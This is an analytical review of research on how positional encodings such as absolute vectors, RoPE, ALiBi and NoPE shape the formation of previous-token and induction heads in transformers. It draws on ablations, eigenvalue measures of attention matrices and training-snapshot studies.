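Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on lists of $N$ items, each followed by its label. Each list ends with one more item, whose label the model must predict, so a list with eight pairs has 17 tokens. The items come from $K$ classes, each a cloud of points around a random centre in 64 dimensions, and several classes share each of 32 labels. At least one earlier item has the same class as the last one, so an induction circuit can find that item and copy the label after it.

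The model can also memorize which label goes with which class. To tell the two strategies apart, Huang and colleagues tested each model on classes it had never seen and on familiar classes with permuted labels. Memorized labels don't help in either test. In-context accuracy is the average of the two scores.

Having more classes ($K$) or higher burstiness ($B$) in the data favors induction. More classes give the model more to memorize. With higher burstiness, each class in a list occurs more often, so the model has more copies to match earlier in the list. Huang and colleagues combine the two into one measure of data complexity, $K\sqrt{B}$. By this measure, 8,192 classes that occur once per list are as complex as 4,096 classes that occur four times.

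The next experiment compared absolute encoding, RoPE, ALiBi and a combination of absolute encoding with RoPE, varying the data complexity and the number of pairs and averaging over five random seeds. Absolute encoding had the highest in-context accuracy over most of the range. RoPE and ALiBi had similar, lower accuracy, and the combination fell in between. Accuracy dropped for all four as the lists grew longer. With complex data the gap narrowed considerably, and with only eight pairs all four could reach nearly perfect accuracy. The circuit therefore needs more varied data with RoPE or ALiBi, but it can still form.

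Huang and colleagues trained every model until it converged, so their result concerns the final solution and not the speed of learning. Speed may still have determined the outcome. Musat and colleagues showed that the induction circuit gets almost no gradient from an example the model already predicts from memory. If one encoding forms the circuit slightly later than another, the model may memorize the data first, leaving too little gradient for the circuit to form at all. A small difference in speed would then cause a large difference in final accuracy. Memorization is slow with thousands of classes, so even the slower encodings have time to form the circuit, which would explain why the gap closes with complex data.

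The effect of model size is consistent with the same explanation. At fixed data complexity, larger models relied more on memorization, and they needed more complex data to reach 95% in-context accuracy. The required complexity grew faster with extra heads than with extra layers. Huang and colleagues suggest that additional heads give the model more separate places to store associations.

### How closely accuracy follows the previous-token head

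Attention maps from these models suggest where the difference arises. With absolute encoding, one first-layer head clearly attended to the preceding token, and one second-layer head clearly attended to the correct label. Both patterns were fainter with RoPE.

Huang and colleagues also measured each layer's previous-token score. Across runs with different data, the first layer's score had a correlation of 0.72 with in-context accuracy, the highest of any measure they tried. The second layer's attention to the correct labels had a correlation of 0.61. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, explained 91% of the variance in accuracy from these two measures alone.

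The correlation of 0.72 can't show that a weaker previous-token head caused RoPE's lower accuracy, because it comes from runs that differ in their data. More varied data strengthens the previous-token head and also discourages memorization, so head strength and accuracy would rise together even if the head's exact strength mattered little.

The measure also includes attention that isn't needed for the task. Each label has to attend to the item before it, but items gain nothing from attending to the previous label. In a list of eight pairs, half of the 16 tokens with a predecessor are labels, so a head that attended to the previous token perfectly from labels and not at all from items would score about 0.5. A head that uses a table of positions can easily attend to the previous token from every position. A RoPE head's queries depend on token content, so it may do this only from labels. Some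 of the difference in strength could therefore be harmless.

Removing heads gives better evidence that the circuit matters. In a second version of the task, each item consists of two tokens, one from each of two kinds of data. Accuracy fell from 97.0% to 19.9% when Huang and colleagues removed the previous-token head from a trained model, and to 6.2% when they removed the induction head.

They repeated the test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an Alibaba model that reads text and images and uses RoPE. Removing its five strongest previous-token heads lowered accuracy on a classification task from 74% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The test had only 50 questions, so this drop is four or five answers and could be noise. Removing the five strongest induction heads lowered accuracy to 58%. RoPE does not stop large models from forming such heads, whatever handicap it imposes on small ones, as the sharp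 previous-token head in Gemma-7B already showed.

### Does rotation lack discrete cues?

Huang and colleagues suspect that RoPE does worse because rotation lacks the discrete, offset-based cues of absolute encoding. This is hard to reconcile with the mathematics. RoPE gives heads the offsets between tokens directly, while absolute position vectors contain no offsets, so heads have to learn which positions are neighbours.

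The artificial data may be a better explanation. A first-layer RoPE head needs nearly constant queries and keys. In Gemma and Llama3, these come from a component that all embeddings share. The items in this task have no such component, because their class centres are random vectors that average to zero. If $W_K$ has no bias, the keys $W_K x$ also average to zero across classes. A RoPE head would then score the preceding item positively for some classes and negatively for others, whatever its weights.

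RoPE models still reached nearly perfect accuracy on complex data, so they must have overcome this problem. Perhaps they learned biases that supplied the constant component, as Qwen2.5 did. They could also have used the cruder circuit that averages all earlier tokens, which works tolerably well in a sequence of 17 tokens. Adding the same fixed vector to every item and label would be a simple test. If the missing constant component is the cause, this should lower RoPE's data requirement.

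ALiBi and RoPE performed about equally, which suggests that this explanation is incomplete. ALiBi doesn't need constant queries and keys, and the task removes its usual difficulty with the current token. The 32 labels are random vectors in 64 dimensions, so they are linearly independent and a head can learn to give them all the same low score. The distance penalty then favours the nearest item, which is the one just before the label. With a slope of 0.5 and equal scores for all items, that item would get about 63% of the attention. ALiBi should therefore have outperformed RoPE, unless its slopes were too shallow.

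The results with the combined encoding suggest a different cause. If RoPE only lacked information that absolute position vectors supply, adding those vectors should have restored full accuracy, but it didn't. There is no obvious reason for this in the first layer. RoPE always rotates by one step between a token and its predecessor, so the key matrix can cancel that rotation and the table of positions still works.

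Rotation is harder to cancel in the second layer because the last item must attend to a matching item's label anywhere from 1 to 15 tokens back, and the rotation differs at each distance. With the usual base of 10,000, about 30% of dimension pairs rotate by more than one radian over 15 tokens, which makes them unreliable for matching. RoPE's disadvantage on this task may therefore come partly from the induction head rather than the previous-token head.

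T5's learned biases would test Huang and colleagues' explanation more sharply, because they are as discrete a cue for an offset as a model can have. If discrete cues are what matter, T5's biases should do at least as well as absolute vectors.

The task also suits absolute vectors unusually well. With 17 tokens, the head has only 16 associations between neighbouring positions to learn, so it loses little even if it must learn each one separately. Unlike in ordinary text, items are always at odd positions and labels at even ones, so a position vector also shows whether a token is an item or a label. The result is good evidence that absolute vectors help in short, regular sequences, but little evidence about how they affect a language model with a long context.

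### Tasks on which RoPE learns faster

The ranking changes when the task is to measure distance. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, placed two trigger words in random sequences of up to 128 tokens and trained six-layer models to classify the distance between them. RoPE learned fastest and reached 92.6% accuracy on new sequences. Absolute encoding came second and ALiBi did poorly. T5-style biases and NoPE failed, and NoPE reached only 3.5% accuracy.

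Gu and colleagues attribute RoPE's lead to how it combines position with content. An additive bias changes the logit by the same amount for any two tokens at a given distance. RoPE combines position and content by multiplication, so distance can strongly affect the logit between two trigger words while barely affecting other logits. A head can then respond specifically to the distance between those two words.

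They also removed each attention head in turn. In the RoPE model, one head in the first layer handled nearly all the positional processing. Removing it cut accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head made little difference. An eight-layer model showed the same pattern, and performance stayed close to its best when only one or two heads used RoPE. They theorize that whichever head gains a small early advantage receives a larger gradient, and that this advantage grows exponentially as the gradient passes down through the layers. They also proved that gradients from different examples can cancel with ALiBi, but the proof uses specially constructed pairs of examples with exactly opposite gradients, so it doesn't show that such cancellation is common in training.

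A RoPE model can thus quickly learn to concentrate positional work in a single first-layer head, and the induction circuit needs its previous-token head in that same layer. But this head must respond to two known words at any distance, whereas a previous-token head must respond to whatever word is one position back.

T5's biases are probably among the best encodings for a previous-token head, but they were among the worst on this task, so the task's ranking of encodings can't be applied to induction. NoPE's failure is also hard to interpret, because nearly uniform attention at the start of training may have kept its models from learning positions in the 100 passes over the data that Gu and colleagues allowed.

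An additional experiment, which added absolute position vectors to a RoPE model, bears more directly on the choice between encodings. The single critical head disappeared from the first layer, where several heads now processed position together, but a critical head appeared again in deeper layers. The first layer evidently used the absolute vectors when they were available, even though RoPE alone was enough to solve the task.

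*Contextual Counting* (Golkar, Bietti and colleagues, 2024) also found that RoPE trained more reliably than NoPE. The model had to count the ones in each of four bracketed regions of a 512-token sequence of zeros, ones and brackets. The encoder and decoder each had one layer with one head, and the researchers trained three models per configuration. The most accurate model used NoPE, but NoPE models often failed to find a good solution, and RoPE models found one much more often. Absolute encoding and ALiBi did poorly.

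The best models solved the task without a head that attends specifically to the preceding token. In the encoder, each 1 attended to the brackets before it and so recorded which region it was in. In the decoder, a query for a region attended to the 1s in that region and to the start token, and the balance of attention between them gave the count. The best RoPE models learned the same circuit as the best NoPE model, using dimensions that rotate so slowly that position barely affects them. The absolute models had trouble ignoring their position vectors. RoPE's reliability on this task is therefore not evidence that it makes attention to the preceding token easy to learn.

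| Study | Task | Best encoding | Weakest encodings | Preceding token needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Copy the label after a matching item | Absolute | RoPE and ALiBi | Yes |
| Gu and colleagues | Classify the distance between two words | RoPE | T5 biases and NoPE | No |
| Golkar and colleagues | Count ones between brackets | NoPE for accuracy, RoPE for reliability | Absolute and ALiBi | No |

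### Giving the model the preceding token

An encoding that makes the previous-token head easier to learn will speed up the whole circuit only if that head is what holds it back. Olsson and colleagues tested something close to this by changing the keys. In their altered models, each head blends the key at every position with the key before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. In the sequence A B ... A, the key at B now contains part of the key for A, so a query that matches A can attend to B directly. If a match adds $M$ to the logit, the earlier A gets $sM$ and B gets $(1-s)M$. The head attends more to B than to the earlier A when $s$ is below one half.

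As predicted, the change let one-layer models form induction heads and made the sudden improvement in in-context learning happen earlier in models with more layers. This is strong evidence that access to the preceding token limits how quickly induction heads form, because the models differed from ordinary ones only in their keys.

Blending keys doesn't quite isolate the previous-token head, however, because it makes two steps unnecessary. In an ordinary model, that head has to learn to attend one place back, and then the two layers have to learn compatible ways to write and read the identity of the token there. A positional encoding can directly help only with the attention, so if the writing and reading take longer to learn, a better encoding would help little.

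A more recent experiment combined a similar change with different rotary frequencies. Maitra (2026), in *Momentum Attention*, added to each query and key a multiple $\gamma$ of its difference from the one before, after the rotation. For the keys, this gives

$$\hat{k}_j = k_j + \gamma\,(k_j - k_{j-1}) = (1+\gamma)\,k_j - \gamma\,k_{j-1}$$

The minus sign is useful if the head learns to give matching tokens a negative score, $-M$. With only the change to the keys, the earlier A then gets $-(1+\gamma)M$ and B gets $+\gamma M$, so the head attends to B rather than A.

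Maitra trained two-layer models to recall the partner of an item from a chain of 16 pairs. The experiment covered 20 rotary frequencies and 20 values of $\gamma$, with five seeds for each combination. The table shows accuracy without the added term and with it, at the best value of $\gamma$:

| Rotary frequency (radians per token) | Without the term | With the term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.447 | 0.778 | 0.331 |
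| 0.099 | 0.461 | 0.728 | 0.267 |
| 0.219 | 0.466 | 0.612 | 0.146 |
| 3.14 | 0.477 | 0.564 | 0.087 |

Without the term, recall was about equally poor at every frequency. In a smaller experiment with chains of eight pairs, it was 36% at the lowest frequency and 37% at the highest. Low frequencies therefore do not explain why these models failed.

The scores are probably equal because the previous-token head needs fast rotation and the induction head needs slow rotation, so any single frequency makes one of them difficult to form. The added term supplies the preceding token without a previous-token head. It helps most at low frequencies, where matching already works, as expected if the previous-token head is the bottleneck there.

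Maitra explains the pattern differently. Even if two neighbouring tokens are identical, rotation makes their keys differ by $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times the length of a key, where $\theta$ is the frequency. This difference is 2% of the key's length at the lowest frequency and 200% at the highest, so at high frequencies the added term is largely due to rotation and contains little information about the tokens. Both explanations predict larger gains at low frequencies, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. The reported gains are probably somewhat too large, since they come from the best of 20 values of $\gamma$.

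A follow-up paper, *Phase Space Attention* (Maitra, Sood and colleagues, 2026), tested which part of the change matters. In small one-layer models, changing only the keys gave an accuracy of 0.949, compared with 0.811 for changing both keys and queries. Changing only the queries left accuracy below chance. This matches what the induction circuit requires. In the sequence A B ... A, B's key has to contain information about A, while the query already contains the current token. The follow-up also corrects the first paper, which credited a term that compares the token before the query with the token before the key. That term would favour the earlier A instead of B.

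In the follow-up's twelve-layer model with 91 million parameters, induction appeared in all three seeds after an average of 717 training steps with $\gamma = 0.8$. Without the term, it appeared in two of three seeds and took 2,700 steps. An ordinary model of this depth has more than enough layers for the circuit, so the delay came from learning it rather than from a lack of layers.

The bottleneck isn't universal, though. Maitra and colleagues found that on another induction task, with randomised offsets, small models did best without the term at every depth tested. The unmodified model reached 99% accuracy within 500 steps. When an ordinary model forms the circuit that quickly, making the preceding token easier to reach can't help much.

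### What differs besides the encoding

The same experiments show that an effect of the learning rate can easily be mistaken for an effect of architecture. In the 91-million-parameter model, induction did not appear with $\gamma$ above about 0.9. When Maitra and colleagues cut the learning rate for $\gamma = 1$ to one ninth of its original value, keeping the same data and initial weights, induction appeared in two of three seeds. Encodings also change the size of the gradients, so using one learning rate for all of them may favour some over others.

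The two studies may disagree partly because they used different optimizers, although the difference between their tasks is probably more important. Huang and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.001, which takes small steps wherever gradients are small. Gu and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. An encoding that gives the previous-token head a weak initial gradient would therefore slow the head's formation more under SGD than under AdamW.

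Training to convergence doesn't remove the influence of speed either. The circuit usually appears abruptly after a plateau, so an experimenter could mistake the plateau for convergence and stop before the model with the slower encoding has formed the circuit.

*Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* reports that a simple equation using only batch size and context length predicts when induction heads form. Step counts are therefore not comparable between studies with different settings, such as 17-token lists in batches of 128 and 128-token sequences in batches of 512 or more.

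*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that formation depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens repeat and how reliably they do so. It defines frequency as the share of tokens that occur for the second time in the context, and reliability as the share of those tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D A B E C F, three of the nine tokens are second occurrences, and only A has the same successor as before, so frequency and reliability are both one third. When both are high, local repetition alone is enough for induction heads to form, but when both are low, other properties of the data matter too. A comparison of encodings might therefore find no difference on highly repetitive data but a large difference on less repetitive data.

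For RoPE, the base matters too. Gu and colleagues trained models with 16 dimensions per head, or eight rotating pairs. With the usual base of 10,000, only three of these pairs turn by at least 0.1 radians per token. A smaller base would provide more fast pairs for the previous-token head but leave fewer slow ones for the induction head. The best base for a small model with short sequences may be far from 10,000, so a run with a single base can't show how well RoPE works in general.

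No one has settled how NoPE compares, either. Huang and colleagues did not include it, and a two-layer model would have been a poor test because the known construction without an encoding needs three layers. The tasks on which NoPE was tested did not require a previous-token head.

A matched experiment would compare learned vectors, sinusoidal vectors, RoPE with several bases, ALiBi, T5's biases and NoPE in three-layer models of the same size, with a start token on every sequence. All the models would train on the same data in the same order, with repetition frequency and reliability varied separately, and with both short and long contexts. Each encoding would get its own tuned learning rate under both kinds of optimizer. The experiment would need many seeds, because Musat and colleagues found that initial weights can determine which version of the circuit forms. It would mainly measure how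 many training tokens it takes for the previous-token score, the prefix-matching score and the loss on the second copy to each pass a fixed threshold.

A second set of runs would fix one early head in every model to attend only to the preceding token and train everything else. If the encodings then formed the circuit equally fast, their earlier differences must have come from learning to attend to the preceding token. If RoPE and ALiBi still lagged behind absolute vectors, the lag would more likely come from the induction head. NoPE would be the most informative case, since it otherwise has to learn to locate the preceding token from the causal mask.

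## Whether models with different encodings end up with different circuits

GPT-2, which has learned position vectors, and Pythia-410m, which has RoPE, both formed a circuit in which a previous-token head feeds an induction head through K-composition. The circuits are the same at the level of whole heads, but the weights inside the previous-token head differ with the encoding. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) compared these weights in seven pretrained models, followed two models through training, and trained small models under penalties that blocked their usual solution.

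Li measured how strongly each earlier head's output feeds into the matching done by three induction heads in each of the two models. The main previous-token head ranked first each time, out of 60 to 176 earlier heads. In GPT-2 this is head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero). The three induction heads in GPT-2 draw on a previous-token head, though the model may also use the pointer route that Olsson and colleagues described.

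### Symmetric and antisymmetric attention

A head's logits depend on its query and key matrices only through their product, $M = W_Q^{\top} W_K$. Leaving aside the constant $\sqrt{d}$ and any rotation, the logit is $x_i^{\top} M x_j$. Any such matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

$$M_S = \frac{M + M^{\top}}{2}, \qquad M_A = \frac{M - M^{\top}}{2}$$

The symmetric part gives two vectors the same score whichever is the query, while the antisymmetric part changes sign when they swap roles. If the score is 3 with $x$ as the query and $y$ as the key, and 1 with the roles swapped, the symmetric part contributes 2 in both cases, and the antisymmetric part adds 1 in the first and subtracts 1 in the second. Matching identical tokens is symmetric, but attending to the preceding token is directional, because position 8 should attend to position 7 but not the reverse.

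Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) used this split to compare training objectives in *The underlying structures of self-attention*. Models trained to fill in hidden words had more symmetric matrices than models trained to predict the next token. All seven of Li's models predict the next token, so the objective can't explain differences between them.

Li's main measure uses eigenvalues. If a matrix only stretches a vector, without turning it, the factor by which it does so is an eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues. A rotation by an angle $\omega$ in a plane turns every vector, and its eigenvalues are the complex numbers $\cos\omega \pm i\sin\omega$, whose imaginary parts reflect the turning. Li adds up the imaginary parts and divides by the total size of the eigenvalues $\lambda_r$:

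$$D = \frac{\sum_r |\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|}$$

This measure is 0 for a symmetric matrix and $|\sin\omega|$ for a pure rotation. It averages 0.61 for random matrices with the same singular values as GPT-2's heads, so a high value doesn't prove that a head has learned a rotation.

### The strongest previous-token heads in seven models

Li ranked each model's heads by $D$ and looked up the percentiles of the five with the highest previous-token scores. A percentile of 0.89 means that 89% of the model's heads are less rotational than that head.

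| Model | Encoding | Dimensions per head | Median percentile of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned vectors | 64 | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned vectors | 64 | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned vectors | 128 | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 96 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on 25% of dimensions | 64 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on 25% of dimensions | 128 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE on all dimensions | 128 | 0.79 |

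The three RoPE models score highest, and they still do if one uses the top one, three or ten heads instead of the top five. Head size doesn't explain the gap, since GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-410m all have 64 dimensions per head. Only one of the 35 ways to choose three models from seven picks the three highest values, so Li's exact p-value is 1/35, or 0.029, the smallest that seven models can give. A two-sided test would double it to 0.057, and the two Pythia models are closely related, so they aren't fully independent samples.

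The contrast also disappears when all heads are considered together. Across a whole model, $D$ correlates positively with the previous-token score in all seven cases, with coefficients from 0.25 to 0.62. Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, split the attention scores of 1,776 heads into the same two parts on real text. The antisymmetric part was larger in 48 of 720 heads in GPT-2 Large and in 17 of 384 in Pythia-410M. By that count, Pythia-410M, the RoPE model, is slightly more symmetric.

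The term "rotational" also needs care, because the previous-token heads of the RoPE models have a $D$ close to 0.61, the value for a random matrix. The median head in these models has fallen to between 0.40 and 0.45, so the previous-token heads stand out mainly because they stayed near the random value while other heads became more symmetric. This may be because a rotary previous-token head relies on nearly constant queries and keys and makes little use of the rest of its matrix, whereas a head that matches tokens must give high attention scores to similar tokens.

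### Head 4.11 and the symmetric look of absolute models

In absolute models, the lookup table that previous-token heads use to match adjacent position vectors is not symmetric. It matches the query at position 8 with the key at position 7, but not the query at 7 with the key at 8. If the position vectors are unrelated to each other, the table's symmetric and antisymmetric parts are equally large, as in a random matrix. This conflicts with Li's explanation that these heads look symmetric because matching adjacent position vectors is a symmetric operation.

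A trained head could look more symmetric for either of two reasons. It could match each position with both of its neighbours:

$$M = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \left( p_t\, p_{t-1}^{\top} + p_{t-1}\, p_t^{\top} \right)$$

Position 8 then gives positions 7 and 9 the same score, and the causal mask hides position 9.

Alternatively, the position vectors could change slowly from one position to the next. For a sine-cosine pair with frequency $\omega$, stepping back one place is a rotation by $\omega$, so $D$ is 0.84 at 1 radian per token but only 0.10 at 0.1 radians. The positional kernel splits in the same way:

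$$\cos(\omega(\Delta - 1)) = \cos\omega \cos\omega\Delta + \sin\omega \sin\omega\Delta$$

The first term comes from the symmetric part and, for slow pairs, is larger at the current token than at the preceding one. The second comes from the antisymmetric part and moves the peak to the preceding token. The head depends on this second term, even though it is small in slow pairs.

GPT-2's head 4.11 fits this second explanation better. It ranks at the 22nd percentile for rotation, yet deleting its antisymmetric part raised the loss on an induction test by about 50%. If the head simply matched both neighbours, the deletion would have changed nothing. It is still unclear whether the head reads the helix of GPT-2's position vectors, because it is in the fifth layer and its input includes the output of the first four layers.

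The evidence is better for the first layer. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) separated position from content in GPT-2's first-layer heads. The heads' positional kernels tended to keep the same shape regardless of the query's position, and depended only weakly on the current token. GPT-2's learned absolute position vectors had therefore come to support attention by distance, so these heads behave more like RoPE heads than one would expect from their weights.

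Deleting the antisymmetric part of one induction head, 5.1, raised the loss far more, from 0.21 to 1.77. Li had expected induction heads to look directional, but they looked symmetric, like heads that match content. The large effect on 5.1 still makes sense, because an induction head's query reads the current token from one part of the residual stream and its key reads the previous-token head's output from another, so the comparison has a direction. Deleting the antisymmetric part halves the strength of such a comparison.

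In GPT-2 as a whole, the symmetric part matters more. When it was deleted from one head at a time, the increases in ordinary loss added up to 2.60 over all heads, compared with 0.39 for the antisymmetric part.

### BLOOM's heads

Li's explanation for BLOOM, the one ALiBi model, is that the distance penalty already supplies position, so the query-key matrix needs no positional structure. But the penalty favours the current token, and the matrix has to overcome that for a head to attend mainly to the preceding token. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) lists the slopes of a BLOOM model with 16 heads per layer, which range from 0.71 to 0.0039. With the steepest slope and equal content scores, the current token gets 51% of the attention and the preceding one 25%.

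Giving every token a low score against itself is a symmetric operation with negative eigenvalues, and $D$ ignores the sign of real eigenvalues. BLOOM's low percentile is therefore equally consistent with a head that suppresses the current token and a head with no positional structure. Checking the eigenvalues' signs would help distinguish the two.

ALiBi may also determine where in a layer each kind of head can form. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) found that 31% to 44% of the heads in four BLOOM models, with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, gave most of their attention to the first token. In models with 16 heads per layer, these were mostly heads 9 to 15. Schallon attributes this to the steepest distance penalties, but by the paper's own formula these heads have the shallowest penalties, with slopes from 1/32 to 1/256.

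Some of the heads that Schallon counts as collapsed could be idle induction heads, since shallow slopes suit induction heads, and these attend to the first token when they find no match. Schallon classified the heads on a prompt chosen for dense and varied language, and a test on repeated random tokens would show which of them become active. Resetting and retraining 108 of these heads in one model lowered perplexity on the training text from 16.99 to 15.13 but raised it on other prompts from 21.45 to 27.52, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the original heads were useful.

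### Removing the rotary phase

Li's $M$ leaves out the rotation that RoPE applies at each position, so its eigenvalues are only an indirect sign of how a rotary head works. A RoPE head's logit is a sum of cosines, each of which splits, as above, into a cosine term that treats earlier and later tokens alike and a directional sine term. For a more direct test, Li removed the sine terms from the kernel of one head at a time and measured the loss on the induction test.

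For a pair that turns by 1 radian per token, this changes the ideal kernel from 0.54, 1 and 0.54 at distances 0, 1 and 2 to 0.54, 0.29 and −0.22, so the current token scores highest instead of the previous one.

| Model | Head with the largest effect | Rank by previous-token score | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 1st of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 1st of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
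| Llama-3-8B | 14.26 | 2nd of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Li tried every head in all three models, and the head with the largest effect was always one of the two strongest previous-token heads. If the effect were unrelated to previous-token scores, the probability of this result would be about one in a hundred million. In Llama, the strongest previous-token head is in the first layer, which Li considers too early to feed the induction heads. That reason seems weak, since two-layer models have their previous-token heads in the first layer, and its output stays available to later layers.

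Between 92% and 99% of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01. The other heads with previous-token scores above 0.5 had almost no effect, either because several heads can do the same job or because they serve some other purpose. A sharp previous-token head in a large model is therefore weak evidence that induction depends on that head.

The link between the rotary phase and $D$ is looser. Li measured how much of the association between $D$ and previous-token attention is accounted for by each head's use of the rotary phase. In the Pythia models, the phase accounted for 38% to 61% of the association by one statistical method and 10% to 47% by another. In Llama, it accounted for 98% and 70%, respectively. When Li randomly reassigned the rotary dimensions to pairs and frequencies, the resulting phase still accounted for 31% to 38% in the Pythia models. Much of the association therefore depends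 on which dimensions rotate at all, rather than on their exact frequencies.

### Pythia during training

Li examined 22 public training snapshots each of Pythia-410m and the smaller Pythia-160m. For the first half billion tokens, every head's values matched those of a random matrix.

The circuit formed between 1 and 4 billion tokens. The head that became the previous-token head put 0.37 of its attention on the preceding token at step 512 and 0.95 by step 1,000, with nearly identical figures in both models. The connection between the heads, induction, and the rotary signature all appeared in the same period. The head rose from the bottom 4% of its model at step 512 to the top 10% at step 1,000 when ranked by the directional share of its rotary phase.

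Li concludes that the signature and the behaviour appear together, with neither leading. The behaviour may start first, since at step 512 the head already favoured the preceding token while its signature ranked near the bottom. But nearly all heads were still close to the random value, so tiny differences could decide the ranking. Either way, the signature did not come early enough to predict which head would become the previous-token head.

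Most of the difference between the main previous-token head and the other heads in the finished models developed after that head had formed. From 4 to 300 billion tokens, the median $D$ of all heads fell from 0.61 to 0.395 in one model and 0.453 in the other, while the $D$ of the previous-token heads stayed about the same. The directional share of the main previous-token head's phase rose only from 0.500, the random value, to 0.578.

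### Training with the usual solution blocked

Deleting part of a trained head shows whether the finished model depends on that part, but not whether the model could have learned to work without it. To test this, Li trained small models from scratch with a penalty on one part of their attention. Each model had two attention-only layers of width 128, with four 32-dimensional heads per layer.

Every training sequence had its own random rule for which token follows which. The next token obeyed the rule 90% of the time and was random otherwise. Because the rule changed with every sequence, a model couldn't memorize it and had to use induction. Li trained each configuration with five random seeds:

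| Encoding | Penalty on | Average steps to formation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | nothing | 600 | |
| Learned vectors | the antisymmetric part of $M$ | 1,740 | 2.9 times |
| RoPE | nothing | 940 | |
| RoPE | the antisymmetric part of $M$ | about 1,560 | 1.7 times |
| RoPE | the sine terms | about 1,300 | 1.4 times |

Every run formed the circuit and reached the same final loss. The penalties drove the penalized part close to zero, as intended.

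Without penalties, models with absolute position vectors formed the circuit about a third sooner than models with RoPE, which is consistent with the higher accuracy of absolute vectors in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. All five absolute runs formed it at exactly step 600. The RoPE runs averaged step 940 with a standard deviation of 55, which matches three runs at step 900 and two at step 1,000, so Li probably checked only every 100 steps. The gap of about 300 steps between the encodings is well above that interval.

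Models with RoPE but without sine terms still learned to attend one place back. A single cosine peaks at distance 0, but a head can move the peak to distance 1 by subtracting a fast wave from a slower one. With the usual base, the two fastest pairs in a 32-dimensional head rotate by 1 and 0.56 radians per token. Taking 2.6 times the slower wave and subtracting the faster one gives 1.60, 1.66 and 1.54 at distances 0, 1 and 2. The preceding token scores highest, but only by 0.06, compared with 0.46 under the ordinary kernel. The head would therefore need much larger weights, and more pairs to suppress false peaks further back, which could account for the delay.

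When Li penalized the antisymmetric part of $M$ in the RoPE models, the kernel of the previous-token head did not change noticeably. $M$ could be symmetric because the rotation already encoded direction. A model with absolute positional encoding lacks this rotation, so if $M$ is symmetric, only the causal mask can distinguish the preceding token from the following one.

That makes the 1.7-fold delay in these RoPE models puzzling. The penalty seems to have applied to both layers. If so, it would also have made matching harder for the induction head, which compares a token in one part of the residual stream with a mark in another. The same would hold for the absolute models, so the previous-token head may explain only part of their delay of about 1,200 steps, compared with about 600 for the RoPE models.

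The penalty itself may also slow learning. Li cites a companion experiment that steered absolute models towards the symmetric solution without forbidding the other one. Those models took 1.3 times as long as usual to learn, compared with 2.9 times under the penalty.

### A default or a limit

Li infers that the encoding affects which solution training finds first, but that training can still find others. The results from the small models support this well, because with either encoding, training found a different solution when the penalty blocked the usual one.

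In a related experiment at a larger scale, Jamil and Kapadia trained language models with 125 million parameters whose attention scores consisted only of an antisymmetric part and a learned penalty on each token's score for itself. Perplexity was 31.1, compared with 27.9 for ordinary attention, so a model can do without most of the symmetric part with a moderate increase in perplexity. They did not measure induction, so it is unknown whether these models formed the same circuit.

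Li's inference is harder to extend to large models, mainly because the small models with absolute encodings don't resemble the large ones. The small models quickly learned a directional solution, and requiring symmetry hurt them more than any other constraint. The previous-token heads of GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo, however, look symmetric. Li points out that large models train on about a thousand times more data, which gives them time to reach the symmetric solution. This explains how they could reach it, but not why they would abandon a directional solution that works.

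A simpler explanation would be that the position vectors become smoother during training. A model could start with a directional lookup table and keep stepping back one place throughout, and $D$ would still fall as the vectors came to differ less from one position to the next. Snapshots of an absolute model would show whether $D$ falls as the vectors become smoother, but Li's snapshots are all from RoPE models.

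There is less evidence for the other encodings. The ALiBi evidence comes only from BLOOM-1b1, and Li trained no small ALiBi models. Falcon-RW and MPT, which Schröder and colleagues examined for other reasons, also use ALiBi and would make good additional cases. Llama-3-8B is the only model studied with RoPE on all dimensions, although other researchers have already analyzed previous-token heads in Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. There is no evidence from NoPE models.

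### Where models keep positional information

Gu and colleagues found another difference between encodings in models trained to classify the distance between two words. At each layer, they removed the position vectors from the residual stream and compared the damage with that from removing random vectors of the same length. In models with only absolute position vectors, removing the position vectors did more harm at every layer. In models with both absolute vectors and RoPE, the difference disappeared after the second layer.

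Later layers of an absolute model therefore keep using position vectors, while a model that also has RoPE depends on them only in the first layers. This matters for induction because the pointer route requires position vectors that a later head can read. A model with both encodings could have that route in principle, but if it behaves as it does on this task, the route would be of little use after those first layers.

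Gu and colleagues found that with RoPE, positional work was concentrated in one first-layer head. This did not happen with NoPE, but the comparison is weak evidence because the NoPE model never learned the task. A more useful comparison is with DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which computes the content part of the keys, and all of the values, from a compressed vector shared by the heads in a layer, and adds a small separate part with RoPE. With this design, no single head was indispensable. Accuracy was 88%, compared with 93% for ordinary RoPE. On a counting task that requires no positional information, accuracy was 97%, compared with 69% for ordinary RoPE.

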